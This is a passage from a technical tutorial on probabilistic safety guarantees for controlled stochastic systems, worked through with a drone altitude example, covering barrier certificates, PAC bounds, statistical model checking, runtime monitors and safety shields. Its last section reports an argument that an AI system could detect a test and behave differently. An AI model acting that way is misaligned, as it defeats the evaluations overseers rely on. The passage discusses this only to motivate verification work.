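According to So and colleagues, five later papers had used the false guarantee. Clark's simulations, in which several agents had to avoid collisions, had shown no sign of the problem, but a limited number of finite runs can easily miss a failure that is rare or takes a long time to occur.

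### What unbounded control can and cannot do

Clark's paper also includes a "reciprocal" barrier function, such as 1/h, which tends to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The controller must keep the function's expected growth rate below a limit that falls to zero at the edge. The proof for this type used the same faulty induction, but So and colleagues found no counterexample and proved the result another way.

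Their proof replaces the list of crossings with local time, a measure of how much a random path lingers at a given level, which accounts for infinitely many crossings at once. They use it to construct a process that stays above the barrier function with probability as close to 1 as they like and drifts upward at only a constant rate. Doob's inequality, a relative of Ville's, then shows that the probability of this process exceeding a value K by any fixed time falls to zero as K grows. Almost surely, then, the barrier function never becomes infinite and the system never crosses the edge.

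The price appears when the condition is written in terms of h. For the function 1/h, the push away from the edge must be at least about

(noise strength)² / h

The continuous-time drone has a squared noise strength of 0.0124 m² per second, so it needs a push of 12 cm per second at 10 cm from the edge, 1.2 m per second at 1 cm, and 12 m per second at 1 mm. No motor can deliver the required push all the way to the edge.

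So and colleagues' condition on the push near the edge implies that an unbounded push is not enough for the guarantee, though some researchers had attributed the guarantee to unbounded control. With constant noise, the system can still reach the edge if the push grows only like 1/√h. The reciprocal condition makes the push grow like 1/h, which is the slowest power that works, and its coefficient is about twice the smallest that would suffice.

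An engineer who reads "safe with probability 1" in a paper on control barrier functions should therefore check the type of function and the limits on the input.

### LUCID and learning a certificate from transitions

Calculating the expected value in the growth condition requires knowing the dynamics and the noise distribution. LUCID, a tool by Casablanca and colleagues, instead estimates this value from recorded transitions and treats the whole closed loop, including a neural-network controller, as a black box.

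LUCID first estimates the expected next value of B at any state as a weighted sum of B's values at the recorded next states. The weights depend mainly on how close each record's starting state is to the state in question. LUCID then writes B as a sum of a few sine and cosine waves. Every condition is linear in the amplitudes of these waves, so a linear program can search for the B with the lowest failure bound η + cT. The program checks the conditions only on a grid of states, with a safety margin large enough to cover the states in between.

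The method assumes that transitions are independent, that their starting states are spread uniformly over the state space, and that sensors measure the full state.

| System | Horizon | Guaranteed safety probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional linear system | 15 steps | 93.1% | 1 s |
| First nonlinear benchmark | 5 steps | 63.2% | 4 min 38 s |
| Second nonlinear benchmark | 5 steps | 51.6% | 3 min 20 s |
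| Car overtaking under neural-network control | 5 steps | 53.7% | 94 min |

Simulations from selected starting states gave safety probabilities of about 95% to 100%. The linear system, which closely resembles the drone, has a controller that halves the error at each step and noise that also has a standard deviation of 0.1. It becomes unsafe at 0.9. From the worst permitted start, at 0.5, its true failure probability is below one in 10 billion, compared with LUCID's bound of 6.9%.

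The larger problem is that the percentages for the two nonlinear benchmarks, each with 1,000 recorded transitions, certify safety only for the distribution estimated from the data, as Casablanca and colleagues state. Those two figures have no confidence level for the real system. LUCID can add one by requiring the growth condition to hold for every distribution within some radius of the estimate, but the engineer then has to justify the radius, and a larger radius weakens the guarantee.

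As with DARSY, transitions pooled from drones with different offsets would make LUCID treat θ as fresh noise.

### PAC guarantees for a finite time

In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the engineer knows the dynamics f exactly but not the distribution of the noise. The noise must be bounded and independent from step to step, and the engineer has N recorded values of it.

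Their main method looks for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and satisfies

h(next state) ≥ 0.99 h(x)

for every safe state x and every recorded noise value. Wherever h is positive, none of the recorded disturbances can make it negative in one step. The open question is how often a new disturbance could.

The scenario approach gives the answer. If h is a sum of m fixed functions with adjustable coefficients, it suffices that

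N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/δ) + m)

Then, with confidence 1−δ, the probability that a new disturbance satisfies the inequality at every safe state is at least 1−ε. The formula contains m because the solution of a convex problem with m unknowns depends on at most about m of the sampled constraints, so the other samples act as a test that the solution has passed.

A run that starts where h is positive therefore stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1−ε)ᵏ. In the first example, which has two state variables, a polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients. For ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 4,382 samples. The resulting region covers 65% of the safe set, and a run that starts anywhere in it stays safe for five steps with probability at least 95.1%. A search that required the inequality to hold for every possible disturbance found no region with degree four, and a region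 covering 45% of the safe set with degree eight.

The bound weakens quickly over time. After 60 steps, the same certificate guarantees only 55%. Guaranteeing 99% for 60 steps would require about 260,000 samples, and the computation already took almost eight minutes with 4,382.

The confidence applies to all states at once, which matters when the system takes more than one step. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound from VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. This bound allows more general families, but by its formula the example would need about 66,000 samples, and the confidence holds for each state separately. Such a result covers one step from a state chosen in advance, but not a second step, because the system could then be in any of infinitely many states. Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about several earlier data-driven certificates, which rely on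 a bound for one fixed function even though the function was selected using the same data.

Another variant replaces the expected value in the stochastic barrier condition with an average over the samples plus a margin. It can succeed where the main method fails. In a model of a jet engine with strong noise, the main method found no region for any ε up to 0.99. The averaging method allowed B to grow by 0.048 per step, compared with 0.038 when the noise distribution was known, and the difference is the chosen margin of 0.01. This variant also covers only one step, and it needs far more data. Its formula requires at least 20 million samples for the first example.

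### PAC guarantees for all time

In a second paper from 2026, three of the same researchers removed the horizon from the bound. Wu and colleagues split a run into two phases. The system first travels towards a robust invariant set, and in the second phase it is inside that set. Risk accumulates only during the first phase, because no permitted disturbance can make the system fail once it is inside the set.

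The certificate for the first phase resembles the previous one, except that h must now grow:

h(next state) ≥ γ h(x), with γ > 1

for every safe state outside the invariant set and every recorded disturbance. Since h has a maximum H there, it cannot keep growing for long. A system that starts where h is at least β must reach the invariant set within K steps, where K is the whole-number part of log(H/β)/log γ, plus one. Each of these steps goes wrong with probability at most ε, so the system stays safe forever with probability at least

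(1−ε)ᴷ

The exponent is K, the number of steps needed to reach the invariant set, however long the system runs afterwards.

The first example shows why this can help. The safe set is a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies the state's distance r from the centre by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. The largest disturbance multiplies r by 0.9 + r², which is at most 1 as long as r² ≤ 0.1, so the invariant set is a smaller disc that covers 10% of the safe set. A worst-case analysis can't certify any point outside it. But d has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so even a point on the edge of the safe set would need a disturbance of about five standard deviations to leave the safe set.

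With ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence, the method needs 1,528 samples for this example. Averaged over three runs, it certified these shares of the safe set:

| Guaranteed probability of staying safe forever | Share of the safe set |
|---|---|
| 1 (the invariant set) | 10% |
| At least 0.8 | 43% |
| At least 0.5 | 74% |
| Any certified level | 86% |

From a point at distance 0.45, the certificate allows two steps to reach the invariant set and guarantees safety forever with probability 0.97² ≈ 0.94. With the same ε, the finite-time method's guarantee is below 5% after 100 steps. The infinite-time method also worked on a system with six state variables, but only 19% of that system's safe set had a guarantee of at least 0.8.

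The guarantee for all time requires more knowledge of the noise than the guarantee for a finite time. The engineer has to know the exact set of possible disturbances, because the proof of invariance uses the most extreme of them. Recorded samples cannot determine this set, and missing even a very rare disturbance, such as the drone's 2 m gusts, can void the guarantee.

Both PAC methods also assume that f contains no unknown parameter. An engineer who knows only a range for θ could require the inequalities to hold for every θ in the range as well as for every recorded disturbance, but the certified region would be smaller. For the drone with θ between −0.1 and 0.1, the infinite-time guarantee would be of little use, because the band is then invariant only if every gust stays below 10 cm, and Gaussian gusts with a standard deviation of 10 cm exceed that about once every three seconds.

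## Testing the guarantee in simulation and on the real system

Every bound computed so far, whether from an interval MDP or a certificate function, applies to a model. Engineers can gather further evidence by counting failures in simulation, to estimate the model's failure probability, and on the real system, to test whether the model describes it. A million simulated flights with Gaussian gusts give a very accurate failure probability for Gaussian gusts, but they don't show whether real gusts are Gaussian.

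### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, software simulates a model many times, counts the runs that violate a property, and computes a confidence interval for the probability of a violation. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that the method needs little memory because it never stores the state space. The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method avoids the exponential growth of finite abstractions.

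The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision and the statistical method. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs using Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 using Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors, is not sound. If the true failure probability is 0.1% and the engineer simulates 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that no run fails. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the "95%" interval contains only zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data has an upper limit of 0.37%.

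Another common mistake is to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. The width depends on the failures seen so far, so this rule tends to stop on samples that happen to give a narrow interval. A sound alternative allocates part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate, then uses that estimate to determine how many more runs to simulate. In Budde and colleagues' survey of the default settings of existing tools, five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method, but only two of the ten that accept a target precision did.

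Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities because a rare but very large loss can dominate them. In one example, the textbook 95% confidence interval from 500 runs contained the true average only 39% of the time. No method for estimating an average can be sound without some limit on how large the loss can be.

### Sampling parameters first and runs second

The engineer can draw a new offset θ for each simulated flight and keep it fixed until the flight ends. The share of failures then estimates the average failure probability over the fleet, but doesn't show how drones differ. To see those differences, the engineer can use a two-level scheme: draw parameter values from their distribution, then determine the failure probability for each value separately.

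Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, apply the scenario approach to this scheme. Suppose an exact calculation shows that the failure probability is below a chosen threshold for each of 1,375 sampled values. If more than 1% of all values were above the threshold, the chance that every sample passed would be less than

0.99¹³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.000001

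The engineer can therefore claim, with 99.9999% confidence, that at most 1% of parameter values fail the check. For 99% confidence, 459 samples are enough. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many parameters or states the model has.

The engineer may also choose the threshold afterwards, as the highest failure probability among the samples. The same formula then bounds the share of values with a higher failure probability. If the threshold is fixed in advance and some samples fail, a second theorem applies. In the drone fleet, about 22% of offsets have a risk above 1% at a given second, so about 304 of 1,375 samples would fail a check at that threshold. The theorem then gives an upper bound of about 29% for the share of such offsets. It covers every possible number of failures but loses some precision. With no failures, it gives a bound of 1.5%, while a Clopper–Pearson bound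 gives 1%.

Badings and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that crosses a valley. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters, which describe the day's weather. They sampled 5,000 days and counted a day as a success if some strategy reached the goal safely with at least 90% probability. With 99.99% confidence, at least 90.6% of days were successes if all wind directions were equally likely, and about 77% if one direction was twice as likely as the others. Sampling and checking took 9.5 minutes. The result assumes that the drone knows the day's weather before it chooses a strategy, so it does not cover a drone that must use the same strategy every day.

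### When each check is an estimate

If the model is too large to check exactly, the engineer has to simulate flights for each sampled offset, and the check can be wrong. Suppose an offset passes if 299 simulated flights in a row are safe. An offset with a failure probability above 1% then has at most a 5% chance of passing. If a share p of all offsets have a failure probability that high, a randomly drawn offset passes with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95p. To bound p by 1% with the same confidence as before, the engineer needs 1,448 offsets instead of 1,375.

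Because the errors for different offsets are independent, wrongly passing a bad offset does little harm. Wrongly failing a good offset is a bigger problem. An offset with a failure probability of 0.1% is well within the limit, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 flights. The 1,448 checks take about 433,000 flights in total, and the result requires every flight to succeed. The engineer can either simulate more flights per offset and allow a few failures, or accept some failed checks and a weaker bound.

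*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) addresses a similar problem for policies that must work in unseen environments. The method learns an interval MDP for each sampled environment. It then combines the uncertainty from sampling environments and from learning each model in one PAC guarantee, which bounds the risk that the policy performs worse than a stated level in a new environment. The user can raise the stated level by accepting a higher risk.

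### Real runs without a failure

Real runs can bound the failure probability without any model of the dynamics. If each run fails independently with probability p, then N runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

3,000 flights without a failure support a failure probability of at most 0.1% per flight. Supporting a bound of one in a billion would take three billion flights without a failure. If each flight lasted a minute, a thousand drones flying nonstop would need nearly six years to complete them.

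*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argue that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A Bayesian calculation also gives weak assurance. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after N safe runs the chance that the next N are also safe is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which is barely more than one half when N is large.

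One failure in N runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure probability from 3/N to about 4.7/N. If the engineers then repair the fault, the earlier runs support a claim about the repaired system only with an argument that the repair introduced no other fault.

The runs must also represent the conditions and systems that the claim covers. If the claim bounds the share of bad drones in a fleet, N must be the number of drones tested, not the number of flights. If 60 randomly chosen drones all pass a reliable test, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the fleet would fail it.

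### What a model adds

A model lets engineers use data from every second of flight to bound the failure probability. Suppose 100 one-minute flights from the correct height all succeed. Counting failures supports a bound of 3% per flight. But the same flights contain 6,000 one-second transitions, which determine θ to within about 0.33 cm per second with 99% confidence. If the estimate of θ is zero, the drone equation gives a failure probability of at most one in seven million per flight.

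This bound is about 200,000 times lower than the one from counting. The difference comes from assuming that gusts are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that the factor 0.8 holds all the way to the edge of the band. We can test these assumptions with the flight log long before a drone fails, because the model also predicts milder events. The drone should be more than 50 cm from the correct height in 0.27% of seconds, or about 16 of 6,000. If the log contains 60 such seconds, the model is almost certainly wrong, even though they tend to come in clusters.

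What to compare is less obvious when the system steers by camera or LiDAR. Waite and colleagues warn that comparing real and modelled images pixel by pixel can be misleading, because a model that puts a false LiDAR reading one ray away from its true position may still produce the same steering. They instead compare the effects of the measurements: the estimated state, the controller's commands, or the number of unsafe events in real and simulated runs.

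### Checking each assumption with prediction errors

The most direct test of the drone equation uses its one-second prediction errors. If θ̂ is the estimated offset, the error is

e(k) = x(k+1) − 0.8 x(k) − θ̂

If the model is right and the estimate is good, these errors are the gusts, so they should have the assumed size, be independent of each other, and average zero at every height and throughout the flight. The table applies these checks to a 1,000-second log. If a row's assumption holds, its warning sign appears by chance in fewer than one log in 300.

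| Assumption | Warning sign in the prediction errors |
|---|---|
| Gusts have a standard deviation of 10 cm | The errors' standard deviation is below 9.3 or above 10.7 cm |
| Gusts have Gaussian tails | Any error exceeds 50 cm |
| Gusts are independent | Successive errors have a correlation beyond ±0.1 |
| θ is constant | The averages of the two halves of the log differ by more than 2 cm per second |
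| The drone behaves the same way near the edge | The average of 16 errors from above 0.6 m is more than 7.5 cm from zero |

The last check is the hardest to carry out because the drone rarely rises above 0.6 m, where the turbulence in the earlier example added 15 cm per second. Sixteen errors measured there would clearly reveal the turbulence, but to collect them the engineer has to start test flights at that height.

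These errors don't reveal every fault. Random jitter in the altimeter produces a negative correlation between successive errors, because a reading that is too high makes one error too large and the next too small. But if the altimeter always reads 30 cm too high, the bias cancels out of the equation for e(k), and the controller holds the reading at the target while the drone hovers 30 cm too low. Only a second sensor or a test on the ground can reveal this bias.

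Gusts can still deviate harmfully from the assumptions when a log passes every check. If successive gusts have a correlation of 0.1, about half of all 1,000-second logs pass the check for independence, but the risk at a given second is 15 times as high as for independent gusts. Similarly, a 6,000-second log without a gust above 50 cm supports only the claim that such gusts occur less than once in 2,000 seconds, while the Gaussian assumption implies about once in 20 days. A careful proof therefore uses the worst correlation and the worst tails that the data and other evidence have not ruled out.

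### Monitors that run during operation

To catch parameters that drift after the tests, a monitor can apply the same checks during flight. One standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up prediction errors and subtracts a small allowance each second:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + e(k) − 2.5 cm)

While θ̂ is right, the allowance keeps reducing the sum towards zero. If the true offset rises by 5 cm per second, the sum grows by 2.5 cm per second on average until it reaches a threshold and triggers an alarm. A second sum detects downward shifts. The threshold determines both the false alarm rate and the detection delay, calculated here with a standard approximation.

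| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, offset rises by 5 cm per second | Average delay, offset rises by 25 cm per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 cm | One day | 66 s | 8 s |
| 292 cm | One year | 114 s | 13 s |

Reducing the false alarm rate by a factor of 365 less than doubles the delay, so the monitor works well against gradual wear. It is too slow for a sudden large fault, such as a jump to 25 cm per second, which carries the drone out of the band in the eighth second even without wind. Protection against such faults has to come from a controller that tolerates them or from sensors that detect their cause.

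A monitor can also estimate how dangerous the current situation is. In *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Badings (2025) considers systems whose current state has to be inferred from observations that may be uncertain. He computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a given set of states, conditional on the monitor's observations. An operator could shut a machine down when the upper bound on the probability of failure becomes too high.

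### Updating parameters

Once the data show that a parameter has changed, the engineer can estimate it again and repeat the verification, which can involve several models. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that estimates parameters from expert knowledge, logs and runtime data and passes results between models that depend on each other. In the paper's example, a robot arm helps a person put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds, and another uses this probability to plan the dressing.

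Suppose each attempt to pick up the coat takes 30 seconds on average and the arm keeps trying. If poor lighting lowers the chance of success per attempt from 0.9 to 0.6, the first model's probability falls from 93% to 83%. The engineer then has to repeat the calculation for the dressing plan.

*Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that represents its belief about a robot's parameters as a set of possible values, which it adjusts after every observation. To test a plan, the controller draws ten values from this belief and simulates the plan with each. It accepts the plan only if all ten simulations are safe, which corresponds to a target of 90% in conformal prediction. It also keeps a backup plan optimized only for safety, and switches to it if the main plan fails.

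In each simulated run, the controller had to fly a quadrotor three laps around a circle under a height limit. The quadrotor's mass and moment of inertia varied by up to 50% from their nominal values.

| Controller | Safe runs out of 100 | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true parameters | 100 | 0.15 |
| Uses nominal values throughout | 10 | 0.16 |
| Plans for the whole initial range, never updates | 74 | 0.41 |
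| Learns a Gaussian-process correction after each lap | 78 | 0.38 |
| Updates its belief at every step | 100 | 0.17 |

The controller that planned for the whole range of parameters was safer than the nominal one, but one plan could not always stabilize such different quadrotors, and some crashed. Updating narrowed the range enough for a good plan to exist.

One hundred safe runs support a failure probability of at most 3%, by the 3/N rule. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. Vahs and colleagues point out that it holds only if the ten values come from the true distribution, which a finite set of possible values only approximates. The final test also reuses the ten values the controller just used to optimize the plan, so they are not an independent sample. The 90% target applies to each plan over its short horizon, not to the whole flight.

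In a hardware test, a small quadrotor carried a weight on a cable of unknown length around a course with three obstacles, without any collisions. After the first lap, the controller had learned enough to take a shortcut below one obstacle, and after the second it also took one above another. It took these shortcuts only when the model included damping of the swinging weight, with coefficients that the controller also estimated. The model without damping predicted more swing than occurred, which led the controller to overestimate the cable length and take no shortcuts. This error made the controller more cautious, but a missing term can also bias an estimate in the dangerous direction.

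### Updating a safety shield

A safety shield is a program that checks each command from a controller and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. An engineer can then safely use an unverified neural network as the controller, provided the shield's model of the system is right. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that model becomes outdated.

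Their simulated vehicle steers around ten obstacles. For each obstacle, the shield keeps the following quantity from becoming negative:

distance to the obstacle − m v² / (2F)

Here m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force, so the second term is the braking distance. The original vehicle, with m = 1 and F = 2, needs a distance of 1 to stop from a speed of 2. If its brakes weaken to F = 0.5, it needs a distance of 4, but an outdated shield still reserves only 1.

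Stolz and colleagues varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5. They ran five trained controllers for 100 episodes each at every setting. With the outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavy or had weak brakes. Updating the numbers in the shield eliminated collisions at every setting without changing the neural networks. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the networks improved performance at high accelerating forces but otherwise made little difference.

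The simulation had no noise, and the update copied the new mass and forces exactly from the simulator. A real vehicle has to detect that its brakes have weakened and estimate by how much. To keep the guarantee, the shield should use the lowest braking force that is plausible given the data, which makes it more cautious than the shield in the experiment.

### Why an earlier guarantee does not carry over

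A guarantee applies to a particular combination of dynamics, parameter range, controller and starting states. A worst-case bound may still hold if only θ changes and it stays within the range the proof covered. For the altitude-holding drone with θ between −10 and 10 cm per second, the highest risk at a given second is 0.13%. This bound remains valid if wear shifts θ from −5 to −8 cm per second, but it fails if θ shifts to −15, where the real risk is 6.7%.

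The engineer can measure the new offset for 100 seconds and correct the thrust. With 99% confidence, the remaining offset is then at most 2.6 cm per second in either direction, and the risk is about one in ten million. This guarantee is better than the original, but it follows from a new estimate and calculation. If the controller corrects the thrust continuously, the proof also has to include the estimate θ̂ in the state, because errors in θ̂ affect the motion.

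Repeated updates also lower the overall confidence, as the many intervals of an interval MDP do. If the controller computes 100 intervals for θ during its service life, each with 99% confidence and from separate data, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 63%. To keep the overall confidence at 99%, each interval must be about 50% wider.

The system must also be in a state from which the new guarantee holds. If the vehicle's brakes fail when it is at a distance of 1.5 from an obstacle and approaching it at a speed of 2, the old shield classifies the state as safe. The updated shield correctly calculates a braking distance of 4, but by then braking can't prevent the collision. To avoid it, the vehicle must either steer away in time or have kept a larger distance from the start.

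Engineers can account for some changes in the original proof. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) derives performance bounds for robot controllers from sampled environments. One version of the bound still holds if the distribution of environments changes, as long as a measure of the difference between the two distributions is at most 0.0819. Engineers still need evidence from the new environments that the change is within this limit.

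## Stating the guarantee

Two correct statements about the same fleet of drones can seem to contradict each other. Late in a flight, the risk of being outside the safe band at a given second is at most 0.14% for every offset up to 10 cm per second, and it is also 5.8% on average. The first statement covers only the 68% of drones whose offset lies in that range. The other 32% have an average risk of about 18% and account for nearly all of the 5.8%. (The exact worst case is 0.135%. Earlier figures gave it as 0.13%, but an engineer who states an upper bound has to round up.)

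### What a complete statement contains

An engineer can prevent such confusion by naming everything that the bound depends on. For a one-minute flight, the list might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| System and controller | x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + θ + w(k), with u(k) = −0.2 x(k) |
| Unsafe set | Height errors of 1 m or more |
| Initial states | The correct height, x(0) = 0 |
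| Horizon | 60 steps of one second |
| What is random | Only the gusts w(k) |
| Parameter set or distribution | Any constant θ between −10 and 10 cm per second |
| Failure bound ε | 6.5% |
| Confidence 1−δ | None, because the engineer assumed the range instead of estimating it |
| Untested assumptions | Independent Gaussian gusts with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a factor of 0.8 up to the edge of the band, an exact altimeter |

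The 6.5% bound is the sum of the risks in each of the 60 seconds. A reader who mistakes 0.14% for the risk of a whole flight is off by a factor of more than 40. For an hour-long flight, the sum exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

If the calculation used data, the last row also depends on the method. Samari and colleagues sort data-driven guarantees into three classes: statistical guarantees, which need samples that represent future runs; guarantees that need a Lipschitz constant; and guarantees that rely on a known structure, such as monotonicity, where a higher starting point never leads to a lower next state. A reader can use the class to decide which assumption to question first.

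### Five forms of guarantee

Let p(θ) be the probability of failure, over the process noise, when the parameter equals θ. Guarantees differ in how they treat the unknown θ. In the last column, failure means being outside the band at a given second late in the flight.

| Form | In symbols | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| One known value | p(θ₀) ≤ ε | 2 in a billion for θ₀ = 0 |
| Worst case | p(θ) ≤ ε for every θ in Θ | At most 0.14% for offsets up to 10 cm per second |
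| Average | E[p(θ)] ≤ ε | 5.8% over the fleet |
| Most values | P(p(θ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1−ρ | At most 1% for 78% of drones |
| Confidence | P(p(θ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1−δ, whatever the true θ | At most 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, after 100 seconds of data that average 5 cm per second |

The known-value form uses a point estimate, and the worst-case form uses an uncertainty set. The average form gives the failure rate of a drone picked at random from the fleet, and the most-values form limits the share ρ of drones whose failure rate exceeds the bound. The confidence form is the PAC guarantee, in which θ is fixed and the bound ε comes from random data.

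Some of these forms imply others:

- A worst-case bound holds for each single value in Θ. It also bounds the average, if every θ that can occur lies in Θ.
- If a share ρ of values lies outside Θ, a worst-case bound over Θ is also a most-values guarantee. The average is then at most (1−ρ)ε + ρ, because a failure probability cannot exceed 1. For the drone, this gives 32%, which is correct but much higher than the true 5.8%.
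- An average limits the share of bad values. By Markov's inequality, the share of drones with a risk above c is at most the average divided by c. An average of 5.8% therefore means that at most 11.6% of drones have a risk above 50%. The real share is 4.6%.
- An average limits the risk at one particular value only if that value has a positive probability m. The risk there is at most the average divided by m. If 10% of drones carry a certain battery and the fleet's average risk is 1%, drones with that battery have an average risk of at most 10%. A single value of a Gaussian offset has probability zero, so the fleet's average gives no bound for a drone with a given offset.
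- A bound for one known value implies nothing about other values. The drone's risk rises from 2 in a billion to 93% as θ goes from 0 to 25 cm per second.

An engineer gets a confidence guarantee by proving a worst-case bound over a set that contains the true θ with confidence 1−δ. A single guarantee can also use different forms for different unknowns. Badings and colleagues prove a worst case over a drone's mass, which they assume is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, with a confidence level for the sampled noise. The confidence level therefore does not account for the possibility that the drone weighs 1.4 kg.

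### Combining ε and δ

Suppose an engineer proves a failure probability of at most one in a million for every θ in a set Θ. The Bayesian posterior gives a 5% chance that the true θ lies outside Θ. The proof does not apply there, so the failure probability could be as high as 1. The overall bound is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%

The figure of one in a million adds almost nothing to the overall bound, which would still be 5% if an engineer reduced that figure to one in a billion.

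Proving weaker bounds on larger sets helps more. If the failure probability is at most 1% on a wider set that contains the true θ with posterior probability 99.99%, the overall bound falls to 0.06%. For the drone fleet, a single set of offsets up to 10 cm per second gives a bound of 32% on the average risk. Adding a second set, with offsets up to 20 cm per second, lowers it to 18%. With five sets, up to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 cm per second, the bound is 10%.

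These calculations need a posterior, and a frequentist confidence level is something else. Suppose a factory test certifies drones as having a failure probability of at most one in a million. It wrongly certifies 5% of bad drones and correctly certifies 95% of good ones. The test has 95% confidence, because no drone has more than a 5% chance of receiving a false certificate. The share of certified drones that are bad depends on the fleet:

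| Bad drones in the fleet | Bad drones among those certified |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% |

If every drone is bad, every certificate is false, even though the test still has 95% confidence. To calculate the chance that a given certificate is true, the engineer needs a prior as well as the confidence level. Here the prior is the share of bad drones.

Adding δ and ε is valid if the sum applies to the whole procedure. Before the test begins, the probability that a drone receives a certificate and then fails on its next flight is at most δ + ε, whatever its θ. In the fleet where 90% of drones are bad, 4.5% of all drones are bad and certified, within the 5% limit. The sum no longer applies once a drone has its certificate, because bad drones make up 32% of the certified drones.

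Engineers can often reduce δ greatly with a much smaller increase in testing. The number of failure-free test flights needed for a given ε is proportional to ln(1/δ), so going from a δ of 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many flights. But such a small δ is meaningful only if the engineer is equally sure of the assumptions behind the test. With strongly correlated gusts, the drone's "99%" interval for θ contained the true value only 62% of the time.

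### Three claims rewritten

The claim "The drone is 99.9% safe" omits the time horizon, the starting height and the range for θ. The drone equation supports a more specific claim: "If gusts are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, then for any constant offset between −5 and 5 cm per second, a drone that starts at the correct height has at least a 99.9% probability of staying within 1 m of it for four minutes." For offsets up to 10 cm per second, the same probability can be guaranteed for only about ten seconds.

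If a drone completes 3,000 one-minute test flights without a failure, we can say with 99% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.16% per one-minute flight in conditions like those of the tests. Saying "we are 99% sure that the drone will not fail" would confuse this confidence level with a probability of safety. A drone with a 0.16% failure probability per flight would have a 99% chance of at least one failure in its next 3,000 flights. If each test flight used a different drone, picked at random, the bound would apply to the fleet's average and not to any single drone.

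The proof behind the claim "A formal proof shows that fewer than one in a million one-minute flights fail" is correct for θ = 0, but θ = 0 was only an estimate. The one-in-a-million bound holds for offsets up to 1.5 cm per second, and the engineer needs a log of about 300 seconds to know θ that precisely. The full claim is: "After a 300-second test flight and a thrust correction, the remaining offset is at most 1.5 cm per second in either direction, with 99% confidence. For every such offset, a one-minute flight that starts at the correct height fails with a probability of at most one in a million." Both claims also depend on the assumptions about gusts.

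For the third claim, δ + ε is about 1%, which is far too pessimistic. The error left after the correction is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.58 cm per second, whatever the original offset was. Averaging over this error gives a failure probability of at most about 2 in ten million per flight, because an offset slightly above 1.5 cm per second is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below. The engineer can calculate this average because the drone equation also holds outside the range. Without a model that holds there, δ + ε is the best available bound.

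### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of advanced AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees of this kind. They argue that tests are not enough, partly because a system could detect that it is in a test and behave differently. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
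- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For the drone, the world model is the equation, including the gusts and the range for θ, and the specification combines the 1 m limit with a failure bound. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible effects.

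Their definition allows a single world model, a set of models or a distribution over models. A guarantee can therefore take the known-value, worst-case or average form, and a complete statement must specify which. The definition also accepts an estimate that converges to a true bound as computing time grows, though such an estimate can be wrong at any finite time. Their scale rates verifiers from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the state space the verifier has covered so far. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the failure probability, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

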